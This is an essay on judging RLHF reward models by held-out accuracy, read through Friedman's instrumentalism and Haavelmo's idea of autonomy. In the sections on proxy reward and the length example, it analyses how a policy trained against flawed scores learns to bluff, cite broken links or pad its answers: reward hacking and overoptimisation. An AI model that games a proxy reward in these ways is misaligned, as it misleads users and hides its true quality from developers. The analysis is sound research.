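# Held-out accuracy as a test of reward models: Friedman's instrumentalism and models used as training targets

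## What a reward model is and what held-out accuracy measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns one number, which should reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot requires scores for far more responses than any group of raters could read. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and use that model to score the rest. Researchers call the AI model that writes the responses the policy. Training the policy to write responses that earn high scores is the central step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

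A developer with a finished reward model must decide whether to train a policy against it. The main evidence is often the model's held-out accuracy. An accuracy of 72%, for example, means that the model gave the higher score to the response people preferred in 72% of the comparisons that were kept out of its training. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and by that rule held-out accuracy seems the right sort of evidence. How much the developer can conclude from it depends on what the percentage counts and how the policy's training will use the scores.

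### From human choices to scores

Reward models are trained on people's choices between responses, which researchers call preference data. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models built at Anthropic. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful one. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

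A single pair carries little information. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label would have been the same whether the annotator cared about the correct name or merely liked the longer, more careful reply.

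To turn such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only the gaps have meaning here, so a score of 4 is neither good nor bad by itself. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Neither does adding 10 to all the scores for one prompt, since raters normally compare responses to the same prompt.

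Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what has to be true of raters for the formula to hold. They assume that each response has one fixed value, and that each rater perceives that value with a personal bias added and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), the formula follows exactly. Assuming one fixed value for all raters is a stronger assumption than the shape of the curve, since a normal distribution would give a very similar model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether raters always have a preference to report, because some labels come from people who formed one only during the task or had none at all.

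Fitting the model is straightforward. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. The developer takes an existing language model, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and adjusts the weights so that the observed choices become as probable as possible under the formula. That amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs,

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) )

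The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 lower, and about 5 if it scores 5 lower. A large mistake therefore adds much more to the loss during fitting than a small one.

### What the percentage counts

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons outside the training data on which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. What the figure shows depends on what the developer held out. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no one supplied both training and test prompts. In a separate experiment, they divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on the new ones. So the models had learned more than the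 quirks of particular people, although all the labellers had come through the same hiring process and worked on the same project.

Held-out accuracy depends on which response in a pair scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose a reward model ranks one pair wrongly by 0.01 and another wrongly by 5. Under Bradley-Terry, the model has about 50% confidence in the first ranking and 99% in the second, but each counts as one error. The reward model of Bai and colleagues scored 86% on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It made three of its errors with high confidence, and in all three the better response admitted ignorance while the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. Training a policy on scores like these would reward bluffing, and a developer could not detect the problem from the 86% accuracy alone.

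Checking the score gaps requires a different test, called calibration. Bai and colleagues grouped their test pairs by score gap and compared the accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry prediction. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very well, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. They took this as a reason to trust the scores as a training signal, but only for responses like those in the training data and within the range of scores they had checked.

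Held-out accuracy is also an average over whatever pairs the test set happens to contain. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tried them on several kinds of pair. These are the results for their model with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Pairs in the test | Reward model agrees with the intended or human choice | Human comparison figure |
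|---|---|---|
| Original summary against a copy with the participants' roles swapped | 97.2% | none given |
| Summary against a labeller's improved edit of it | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from training | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Improved edits that also made the summary shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |

All four rows come from the same reward model. It would score about 80% on a test set split evenly between the first and last kinds of pair, which is not its accuracy on either kind.

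To train a policy, a reward model needs to be accurate on the pairs of responses that policy will produce, and these tend to be hard to rank. When Bai and colleagues tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data held fewer of them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so accuracy on a benchmark full of other models' responses may mislead.

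### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. For a rater drawn at random, predicting A will be right 70% of the time, and no predictor given only the prompt and the two responses can have a higher expected accuracy on that pair. Over a whole test set, the highest expected accuracy is the average share of raters who prefer the majority's choice in each pair.

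A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two raters agree, although papers often print the two figures together and readers may take agreement as the ceiling. If each rater's choice is an independent draw from a 70/30 split, two raters agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a perfect predictor would be right 70% of the time. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, almost the same as the reward models' accuracy of 72.4%. Under the same independence assumption, 72.6% agreement implies a ceiling of about 84% if every pair had the same split, but only 72.6% if some pairs were unanimous and the rest were split evenly. Other mixtures give ceilings in between. Those reward models may therefore have had almost nothing left to learn about their labellers, or they may have been as much as 11 points short, and we can't tell which from the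 agreement rate alone.

The ceiling also depends on how the developer prepares the labels. If five raters vote on the 70/30 pair and the test set records only the majority, the label will be A about 84% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 70% to 84% even though people are as divided as before. Dropping contested pairs also raises the ceiling. The published version of HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, leaves out examples with high disagreement. Where the test has a verifiably correct answer, as in most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), differences of taste do not impose a ceiling.

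*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets and found real disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of it came from reasonable differences over how long or technical an answer should be, or how to read a vague request, rather than from noise. Bradley-Terry can represent such disagreement as a small gap in scores, but the models tested mostly failed to do so. One leading reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

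Accuracy does not penalise this, because on the 70/30 pair a predictor that gives A a 70% chance gets the same mark as one that gives it 99%. As a remedy for language models that act as judges, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes training them to report the share of annotators who prefer each response. With a suitable scoring rule, such as the squared error of the reported probability, a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the true share.

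### Proxy reward and true reward

A reward model returns a number called the proxy reward. This number is meant to track the true reward, the response's actual value to people, which nobody observes directly. Razin and colleagues use a formal definition in which accuracy means ranking pairs of responses in the same order as the true reward. Test sets built from human choices use raters' labels instead of the true reward.

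The substitution matters when raters make the same mistake repeatedly. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and, Bai and colleagues report, often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model that has learned to score invented links highly will get those test pairs right, because the people who labelled the test set also preferred such links. A model with higher held-out accuracy can therefore be a worse training target.

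### Three uses of the same score

How much any of this matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the developer's use of the scores determines which responses people see.

Using a reward model to score finished outputs applies the least optimization pressure. A developer might use the scores to compare two versions of a chatbot or to pick out weak answers for a person to review. The responses already exist, and the scores do not change them. If the responses resemble those in the test set, held-out accuracy is a fair indication of how well the reward model will rank them.

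In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often used n = 16 when they collected data this way. Only the order of the scores affects which response is kept, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. This is true for best-of-n, but the order has to be right among the highest-scoring responses, where there are the fewest test pairs.

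The usual measure of how far selection or training has moved a policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the starting policy, then average over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the divergence, we rank every response the starting policy could write by its score and let u be the fraction that score lower. For one random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·u^(n−1), since any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must score lower. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the best sample, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For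 n = 16 this is about 1.8, which means that the selected responses are, on a geometric average, about six times as probable as they were under the starting policy. The divergence grows slowly with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took n as high as 60,000 and reached a divergence of only about 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the policy rarely writes the same response twice. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long free-form answers and moderate n, the difference is small.

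Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, over and over. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response from the current policy π, and π₀ the starting policy. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained. Some researchers fix a budget instead of a price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, maximise proxy reward subject to a cap K on the divergence, and treat K as the amount of optimisation pressure.

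Held-out accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, but training depends on it. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If β = 0.5, the earlier mistake of overrating the worse response by 0.01 raises the odds in favour of that response by 2%, while the mistake of overrating it by 5 raises them about 22,000-fold. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, but they move the policy towards it.

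Best-of-n can return only a response that the starting policy wrote in n attempts. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from where the last one finished, so the policy can arrive at responses that π₀ would practically never have produced and that no test set built from π₀ contains. Reinforcement learning comes last in the order for this reason, but the order only describes usual practice, and a short run with a high β may apply less pressure than best-of-60,000. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing pressure across the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Enough pressure from either method can lead to overoptimisation, where true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

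### Judges and recommenders

Reward models are one kind of preference predictor, a model that predicts what people will choose or rate highly. A general-purpose language model also acts as a preference predictor when a developer prompts it to pick the better of two answers. *RRC* (2026) counts these "generative" reward models, which output their judgement in words, as one of the two mainstream types, alongside "discriminative" ones, which output only a score. The engagement model in a recommender system is also a preference predictor. It predicts which videos or posts a user will click on or keep watching, and the platform shows the items with the highest predictions. This is best-of-n with the whole catalogue as the sample. Stiennon and colleagues cite YouTube's promotion of click-bait as an example of what can happen when a system optimises only a rough proxy for what its designers wanted.

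## Friedman's rule: judge a theory by its predictions

A developer who relies on held-out accuracy takes a side in an argument economists have had since the 1950s. Critics at the time complained that economic theory rested on false assumptions, such as that managers compute marginal costs and that markets are perfectly competitive. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that the complaint was irrelevant because economists can judge a theory only by whether its predictions come true.

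### The rule

For Friedman, a hypothesis is a claim about some class of phenomena, such as how prices respond to taxes. Economists test it by comparing its predictions about that class with experience, which he calls "the only relevant test" of its validity. They reject it if its predictions fail often, or more often than a rival's. Passing the test never proves a hypothesis, but economists trust it more as it survives more chances to fail. The comparison with rivals matters in a noisy subject like human choice, where a predictor that gets 28% of comparisons wrong may still be the one to keep if every other available predictor gets more wrong.

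A prediction can be about the past as well as the future. Suppose a hypothesis implies that some event happened in 1906, and nobody has checked. If the records then show that it did, the prediction has succeeded, because the person who made it did not know the answer. The same logic applies to a held-out test, even if the raters made their choices months ago. Friedman adds that it is partly an accident which facts an investigator uses to build a hypothesis and which remain to test it, whereas a developer who splits preference data at random leaves this entirely to chance.

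Friedman argues against testing a theory's assumptions separately from its predictions. Every theory leaves out almost everything, and nobody wants a complete account of the wheat market that includes the colour of the traders' eyes and the chemistry of the soil. A critic who calls an assumption too unrealistic therefore needs some way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. Ignoring a businessman's costs is worse than ignoring his eye colour, but both are real, and looking at him more closely won't show which one matters. An economist finds that out by predicting his behaviour with and without each factor, so testing the assumptions comes down to testing predictions again.

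The best argument in Friedman's essay is that a theory that predicts a lot from a little has to ignore a lot. This leads to the essay's most notorious line: "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Friedman noted that unrealistic assumptions do not by themselves make a theory significant.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2009), in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, points out that the wheat example confuses leaving something out, such as eye colour, with assuming something false, such as that farmers maximise their returns when they don't. Every theory has to be incomplete, but that does not excuse a false one. The same distinction applies to reward models. A reward model that cannot check a response's facts is incomplete, but if it treats a dead web link as a sign of quality, it is mistaken about what makes an answer good.

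### Falling balls, leaves, billiards and firms

Friedman begins with the law that a body falling in a vacuum travels s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. For a compact ball dropped from a 100-foot roof, the formula gives 2.5 seconds, which is very close to the real time even though the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch instead of zero. For a feather, the formula is far off. Friedman says it is foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero without specifying what is falling and under what conditions.

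The ball dropped from an airplane shows that a more realistic assumption can give worse predictions. Between 30,000 and 20,000 feet, the formula has the ball falling for 25 seconds and reaching 800 feet per second. In reality, air resistance stops it from accelerating well before it lands, and the error is much larger than for the ball dropped from the roof. The air is thinner at that height, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth than it was at sea level. The predictions are still worse because the ball falls further and faster, which measurements of air pressure alone would not reveal.

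Whether a theory's errors are large enough to count as failure depends on the alternatives. Friedman compares the theory's accuracy with that of a rival that is equally acceptable in other respects. If another theory is known to predict better but costs more to use, he weighs the gain in accuracy against the extra cost. For a reward model, the more expensive alternative is to have a panel of human raters judge every response.

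In the physics example, Friedman assumes that an obstacle is absent, while in the others he assumes that things have abilities they lack. He supposes, for example, that each leaf on a tree takes its position as if it wanted as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. Leaves do none of this, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they will generally be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, and that this difference will be smaller on the northern slope of a hill. Friedman then prefers a different hypothesis, that sunlight helps leaves grow and so more of them survive where there is more sun. He prefers it because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena, and he denies that its greater realism is a reason to prefer it.

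Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he could solve the equations for the best angles. If asked how he does it, he may say he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman still trusts the hypothesis, because a player who could not reach roughly the same results as the equations would not be an expert.

Friedman treats firms the same way. He argues that an economist can predict their behaviour by supposing that they expand each activity until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, as if managers knew all the relevant cost and demand curves. Managers may well say that they simply price at average cost, but he thinks asking them is about as good a test as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long to test a theory of longevity. He instead supports the hypothesis by appealing to natural selection. Firms that come close to maximising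 their returns prosper and grow, whatever the cause of their behaviour, and the rest lose resources. He gives even more weight to the hypothesis's long record of use without failure, though he admits that this record is hard to document.

The selection argument adds something the rule alone lacks, which is a reason to expect the hypothesis to keep working. That reason has a limit, because competition penalizes only the mistakes that cost firms money in markets they have faced. According to Mäki, the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that anyone who bases the hypothesis on selection is obliged to study how the selection works.

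Reward models go through something similar, since fitting would not produce a model that ranked responses very differently from the raters. This gives us good reason to expect agreement on comparisons like those in the training data, but no such assurance for other kinds of responses.

### The conditions Friedman attached

Friedman thought that choosing a theory takes more than successful predictions. Because observed facts are finite and possible hypotheses are infinite, evidence that fits one hypothesis fits infinitely many. His example is a tax that raises the price of a commodity by exactly the amount of the tax. This could happen under competition with a flat supply curve, under competition with a sloping supply curve if the supply or demand curve shifted by the right amount, or under a monopoly facing a demand curve of a particular shape. More evidence can rule out some of these explanations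 but can never leave just one.

For any reward model r and any finite test set, we can define a second model r′ that gives the same scores as r to the responses in the test set and arbitrary scores to all others. The two models have identical held-out accuracy, even though r′ may give its highest score to gibberish.

Friedman uses simplicity and fruitfulness to choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. A theory is simpler if it needs less initial knowledge to make a prediction. It is more fruitful if its predictions are more precise and cover a wider area, and if it suggests more lines of research. He concedes that nobody can define either notion completely objectively and that the choice is partly arbitrary. In a footnote, he treats econometricians' difficulty in identifying the "structure" behind their data as a special case of this problem of choice.

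The simplicity criterion rules out r′, which needs a list of the whole test set. It works less well for a more realistic pair of models, one that responds to whether an answer is correct and one that responds to whether it sounds confident. If the correct answer has also been the confident one in every comparison so far, the two models have the same accuracy. By Friedman's definition, the model that responds to confidence is simpler, because it can score answers without any factual information.

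Friedman's other condition is that a theory must specify the circumstances in which it works. A formula that works for a ball but not a feather is incomplete without this specification, which he calls "an essential part of the hypothesis". Economists revise it as they gain experience, and applying it always takes some judgement. Near the end of the essay, he complains that too much concern with realistic assumptions had led economists to neglect the limits of their theories. By his standard, a developer who reports an accuracy of 72% without saying which responses it applies to has left the hypothesis incomplete.

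The range of questions a model predicts well can be narrow, as Friedman shows with cigarette companies. To predict how a permanent tax increase will affect the retail price, he would treat the companies as perfect competitors selling identical products. The same model of the same companies fails for price control in the Second World War. Costs must have risen while the legal maximum held the price down, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes. The real companies largely respected the maximum but produced substantially more, presumably because each wanted to keep its market share and protect its brand. Friedman allows that success on one kind of problem should raise confidence about another. The increase depends on how closely related the two problems are, which he admits is hard to judge.

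### What did Friedman mean?

Readers still disagree about how to classify the essay's philosophy. The standard answer is instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and should be judged by how well they predict, not by whether they describe reality. Some readers had already called the essay instrumentalist when the economist Lawrence Boland defended it in 1979. He argued that Friedman's instrumentalism was sound and consistent, and that every critic had been wrong about him. In *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2021) writes that, to an instrumentalist, asking whether a theory is true makes no more sense than asking whether a pair of scissors is true.

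Boland (2003), in *Methodological criticism vs. ideology and hypocrisy*, reported that almost everyone had come to accept his reading, and that most economists agree with instrumentalism as long as nobody mentions Friedman's name. Friedman seems to have accepted the label too. According to Boland, Friedman called the 1979 article "entirely correct", and Galbács (2019), in *Friedman’s instrumentalism in F53*, also records his approval.

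Friedman's essay doesn't fit the instrumentalist reading neatly. He writes that theories should capture the essential features of a complex reality, and that science reveals a simple structure beneath varied appearances, neither of which an instrumentalist needs to say. Mäki therefore calls the essay an "F-Mix", from which readers can assemble several incompatible philosophies, and he assembles a realist one. Saying that a ball falls as if gravity were the only force acting on it describes a real force and leaves out the others, while saying that a leaf grows as if it sought the sun invents the seeking.

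Mäki also rejects the parallel between the vacuum and the profit-maximising firm. Physicists assume a vacuum to remove a minor influence and study the main one, whereas the assumption that firms pursue profit is about the main influence. The proper counterpart of the vacuum would be the assumption that managers have no other motives. If managers do have other motives, the theory may still be right about the profit motive, but it is wrong about its subject if firms do not pursue profit at all.

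Mäki admits that he is partly rewriting the essay, and he sets aside Friedman's example of the leaves because it does not fit his realist reading. *Critical reflections on a realist interpretation of Friedman's 'Methodology of Positive Economics'* objects to this method and argues that even the realist-sounding passages have a plausible instrumentalist reading. The instrumentalist reading is better supported as an account of what Friedman believed, because Friedman endorsed it and Mäki makes no claim about Friedman's intentions.

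Hoyningen-Huene thinks both camps are asking the wrong question. In his view, Friedman was describing how economists work, and drew on three thinkers he never cites. Friedman got the "ideal type", a deliberately purified picture of something real, from the sociologist Max Weber through the economist Frank Knight, and the demand for severe tests from the philosopher Karl Popper. Hoyningen-Huene also distinguishes two kinds of false assumption that Friedman treated as one. An idealising assumption simplifies a real factor and ignores the others, and a scientist can correct it step by step, for instance by adding air resistance. A substituting assumption replaces a real factor with something quite different that has the same effects, as when equations stand in for a billiard player's skill, and it can't be turned into the real factor by a series of small corrections.

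Physicists make substitutions too. In building the first atomic bombs, they relied on the liquid drop model, which treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of continuous liquid, although they knew it consists of separate particles. Hoyningen-Huene argues that a substitution needs some reason to expect the substitute to behave like the original, and that selection provides this reason in Friedman's examples. The final test is still whether the predictions are correct.

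This distinction is more useful to a developer than the label "instrumentalist". Bradley-Terry idealises when it gives each response a single value for all raters, and a developer can correct this by fitting separate values for different groups. The network that computes the value is a substitution. It replaces a person's reading of the response, and its weights need not match any step of that reading. Making the network larger or training it on more data may improve its predictions without bringing it closer to how people judge. The developer therefore needs a reason to expect the network and the raters to keep agreeing, as well as a record of past agreement.

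What Friedman meant is a separate question from whether his method suits people with practical decisions to make. William Frazer and Boland asserted in 1983 that instrumentalism was sound for short-run, practical policy. Hoover (1984), in *Methodology*, questioned that claim without challenging their interpretation of Friedman.

### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson attacked Friedman's doctrine in 1963 and named it the "F-twist". A blog post from the series *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) lays out his argument. A theory's assumptions, A, imply the complete set of their consequences, C. But C also contains A, since every statement implies itself. A and C are therefore logically equivalent, so if all the consequences are true, the assumptions must be true too.

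Anyone who praises a theory with false assumptions for its predictions must therefore be praising only some of its consequences, C⁻. These are equivalent to some weaker set of assumptions, A⁻. If C⁻ is true, so is A⁻, but the success of C⁻ doesn't support the rest of the full set, A. With falling bodies, C⁻ might be the statement that compact balls dropped from roofs obey the formula. The assumption of a vacuum belongs to the part of A that this evidence doesn't support.

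Friedman had already accepted much of this. He says that a theory's axioms can serve as its theorems and the other way round, and he restates the law of falling bodies without mentioning a vacuum. He also explains why people might keep the unrealistic version. Someone predicting where leaves grow on a tree could drop the assumption that leaves seek sunlight and write an endless list of rules instead, such as one for a tree in a level field and another for a tree on a northern slope in a forest. The list would contain no false assumptions, but it is much shorter to say that leaves grow as if they sought sunlight, and anyone using that sentence knows which features of a new place to look at.

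Samuelson's logic also deals with statements that are strictly true or false, while most predictions in economics are approximate or statistical. The blog post expresses doubt that his approach would work in practice for such predictions. A false assumption can yield a nearly correct prediction, without any contradiction, if the falsehood has little effect on the result.

These replies are good, but Samuelson is still partly right. The "as if" sentence is most useful in cases that nobody has tested, and C⁻ gives it no logical support there. In machine learning, support for those cases usually comes from random sampling. If a developer draws 2,000 test comparisons at random from some population and the reward model gets 72% of them right, its accuracy on the whole population is very probably between 70% and 74%. The calculation requires no assumption about what happens inside the model, as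 Friedman would want, but it applies only to the population the developer sampled.

Stanley Wong criticized both Friedman and Samuelson in 1973 for leaving out explanation. Samuelson had done so on principle. Boland, in *The Problem of Induction vs the Problem with Induction*, quotes him as writing in 1964 that scientists never "explain" any behaviour and only find more useful descriptions. Wong wanted a theory to give at least a tentative answer to the question "why?", which a reward model's score does not do.

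### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption

The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, traced the F-twist to Friedman's confusion of three different kinds of statement, all of which he called "assumptions". The table gives Musgrave's definition of each kind, with one example about falling bodies and one about reward models.

| Kind | What it states | Falling bodies | Reward models |
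|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Some factor has a negligible effect on the thing under study | Air hardly affects a ball dropped from a roof | Differences between raters hardly affect which responses are best for most users |
| Domain | The theory applies only in certain conditions | The formula is for compact bodies and short falls | The scores are for responses like those the raters judged |
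| Heuristic | A simplification that helps in developing the theory | Work out the fall without air, then add air resistance | Fit one score for everybody, then allow for groups of raters |

Once these kinds of assumption are separated, Friedman's claim that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions is no longer plausible as a general rule. If a domain assumption almost never holds, the theory almost never applies, which makes it less significant. A negligibility assumption is false only when read literally. A physicist who writes "there is no air" means that the air makes no difference in this case, which is true. Mäki, who builds on Musgrave, concludes that claims that a factor is negligible should be true, however unrealistic the original wording.

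A defender of Friedman can accept all of this and reply that we find out whether the air makes a difference by dropping the ball and timing it. Friedman insists that we reason from the formula's failure for a feather to the falsity of the vacuum assumption, and not the reverse. Even Mäki agrees that nobody can test an assumption directly. Economists who claim to do so are deriving predictions about different data, such as the conduct of individual managers instead of market prices.

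So Musgrave's division is compatible with the rule, and a developer can use the division to choose which predictions to test. A single accuracy figure on a random split doesn't check a domain assumption or the assumption that differences between raters are negligible. Checking the first requires new kinds of response, and checking the second requires new raters, like the fifth group of labellers that OpenAI kept out of training in its InstructGPT experiment.

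### The rule for a reward model

Friedman's essay is about theories that help people understand an economy, but a defender of reward models can use almost all of its argument. The defender has to show that the model predicts raters' choices, not that its weights contain human values. Raters may explain their choices no better than Friedman's billiard player, who says he just figures out his shots and rubs a rabbit's foot to make sure, so a model that copied their stated reasons might predict those choices badly. Fitting has also already moved the weights away from settings that predicted the raters' choices poorly.

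The developer has to show that the reward model ranks responses as people would, and does so better than any rival of similar cost. If the use depends on the size of the gaps between scores, those have to be right too. The developer must also state the use and the range of responses for which this holds, and run many tests within that range that the model could fail. A reward model that passes is fit for that use however it works internally, and it need not contain human values as long as it scores outputs as if it did.

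## Deciding which predictions the model must get right

A developer who follows Friedman's rule must first name the class of phenomena that the reward model has to predict. If the model will be used to grade existing answers, that class is people's judgements of those answers. If it will be used to train a policy, the class is people's judgements of the answers the policy writes after training has changed it, and those answers don't exist yet when the developer computes held-out accuracy.

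Which predictions a reward model must get right also depends on the reward model itself. Suppose a developer fits two reward models to the same comparisons, and one slightly overrates bulleted lists while the other slightly overrates apologies. Training against the first will tend to fill the policy's answers with lists, and training against the second with apologies. The first model must therefore accurately score answers made almost entirely of lists, which the second may never have to score. The formula for falling bodies doesn't raise this problem for physicists, because it doesn't affect what people drop.

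The reward model must also be right about the answers the policy gives during training, not only those it gives at the end, because an error halfway through can push the policy toward answers it would otherwise never have given. The developer also wants to know whether people would prefer the final policy's answers to the original policy's, which requires comparing answers between the two policies as well as within each.

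Economists ran into the same problem in the 1940s, when they began using statistical models to advise governments. They had data from an economy under one set of policies and wanted to know what would happen under another.

### A speed test on a flat road

In a classic illustration from 1944, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined someone driving a car along a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each throttle position. The measurements may yield a very accurate relation between throttle position and speed, good enough for driving the car at any chosen speed. But the relation would explain little about how cars work, and it could fail if some working part of the car changed. Haavelmo contrasted it with the laws of thermodynamics and friction, which describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others.

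He called a relation autonomous to the extent that it would survive changes elsewhere in the system. Economists now usually call such a relation structural. Haavelmo considered all the forms an economy could realistically take, and said that a relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of them. A developer needs only a relation that will survive the changes that training causes.

Haavelmo also separated autonomy from persistence. A relation with very little autonomy can persist for years if the things it depends on don't change. More runs on the same flat road would confirm the throttle relation every time, and a held-out test on a random split of the data is much like more runs on that road.

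He had an explanation for why researchers so often end up with fragile relations. Some factors have a large potential influence on an outcome but hardly vary in the available data, so their actual influence there is small. A researcher finds that an equation fits the data well without them, and drops them. When one of them does vary, the equation fails, and the researcher has already discarded the part of the theory that would have explained why. Friedman's preference for simple hypotheses makes this mistake more likely.

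### When longer answers are usually better

A reward model might learn that longer answers are usually better. Something similar may have happened to the summary-scoring model of Stiennon and colleagues, which was much worse than people at recognising an improved summary when the improvement had also made it shorter. An invented numerical example shows how such a model could pass a held-out test.

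Suppose that readers value each useful point in an answer at 3, and that every word costs them 0.02 in effort:

true reward = 3 × points − 0.02 × words

Suppose also that the starting policy always writes one useful point per 50 words. The number of points is then words/50, so for this policy's answers

true reward = 0.06 × words − 0.02 × words = 0.04 × words

A reward model that simply awards 0.04 per word will rank every pair of these answers correctly. If raters always pick the answer they value more, its held-out accuracy is 100%, even though readers dislike extra words. Haavelmo called a relation like this confluent, meaning that it combines other relations, and pointed out that it can't be more autonomous than they are. The word-counting rule combines a fact about readers with a fact about how the starting policy writes, and training is an attempt to change how the policy writes.

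Now suppose that a question has only six useful points to make, and that training pushes the policy towards ever longer answers.

| Words | Useful points | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 300 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 600 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| 900 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

Up to 300 words, the two rewards agree exactly. Beyond that the policy has nothing left to add except padding, and overoptimisation begins.

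Comparing several reward models on held-out data might not help. Haavelmo showed that if prices and incomes happen to move together in a regular way, an equation with the wrong coefficients may fit the data better than a good approximation to consumers' real demand. Similarly, a developer who chooses the reward model with the highest accuracy could choose a confluent relation over a structural one.

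### A tax with no precedent

Sometimes a decision requires only a fitted relation. In 1953, Jacob Marschak worked out when this is the case. He belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group then at Friedman's university, Chicago. Heckman (1999) retells his argument in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. If a government wants to bring back a policy it has tried before, and economists can adjust for other changes since then, they only have to look up what happened last time. If it wants the same policy at a new level, they have to interpolate or extrapolate. Marschak's main example was a tax on a commodity that nobody had ever taxed, so economists had no earlier results to look up.

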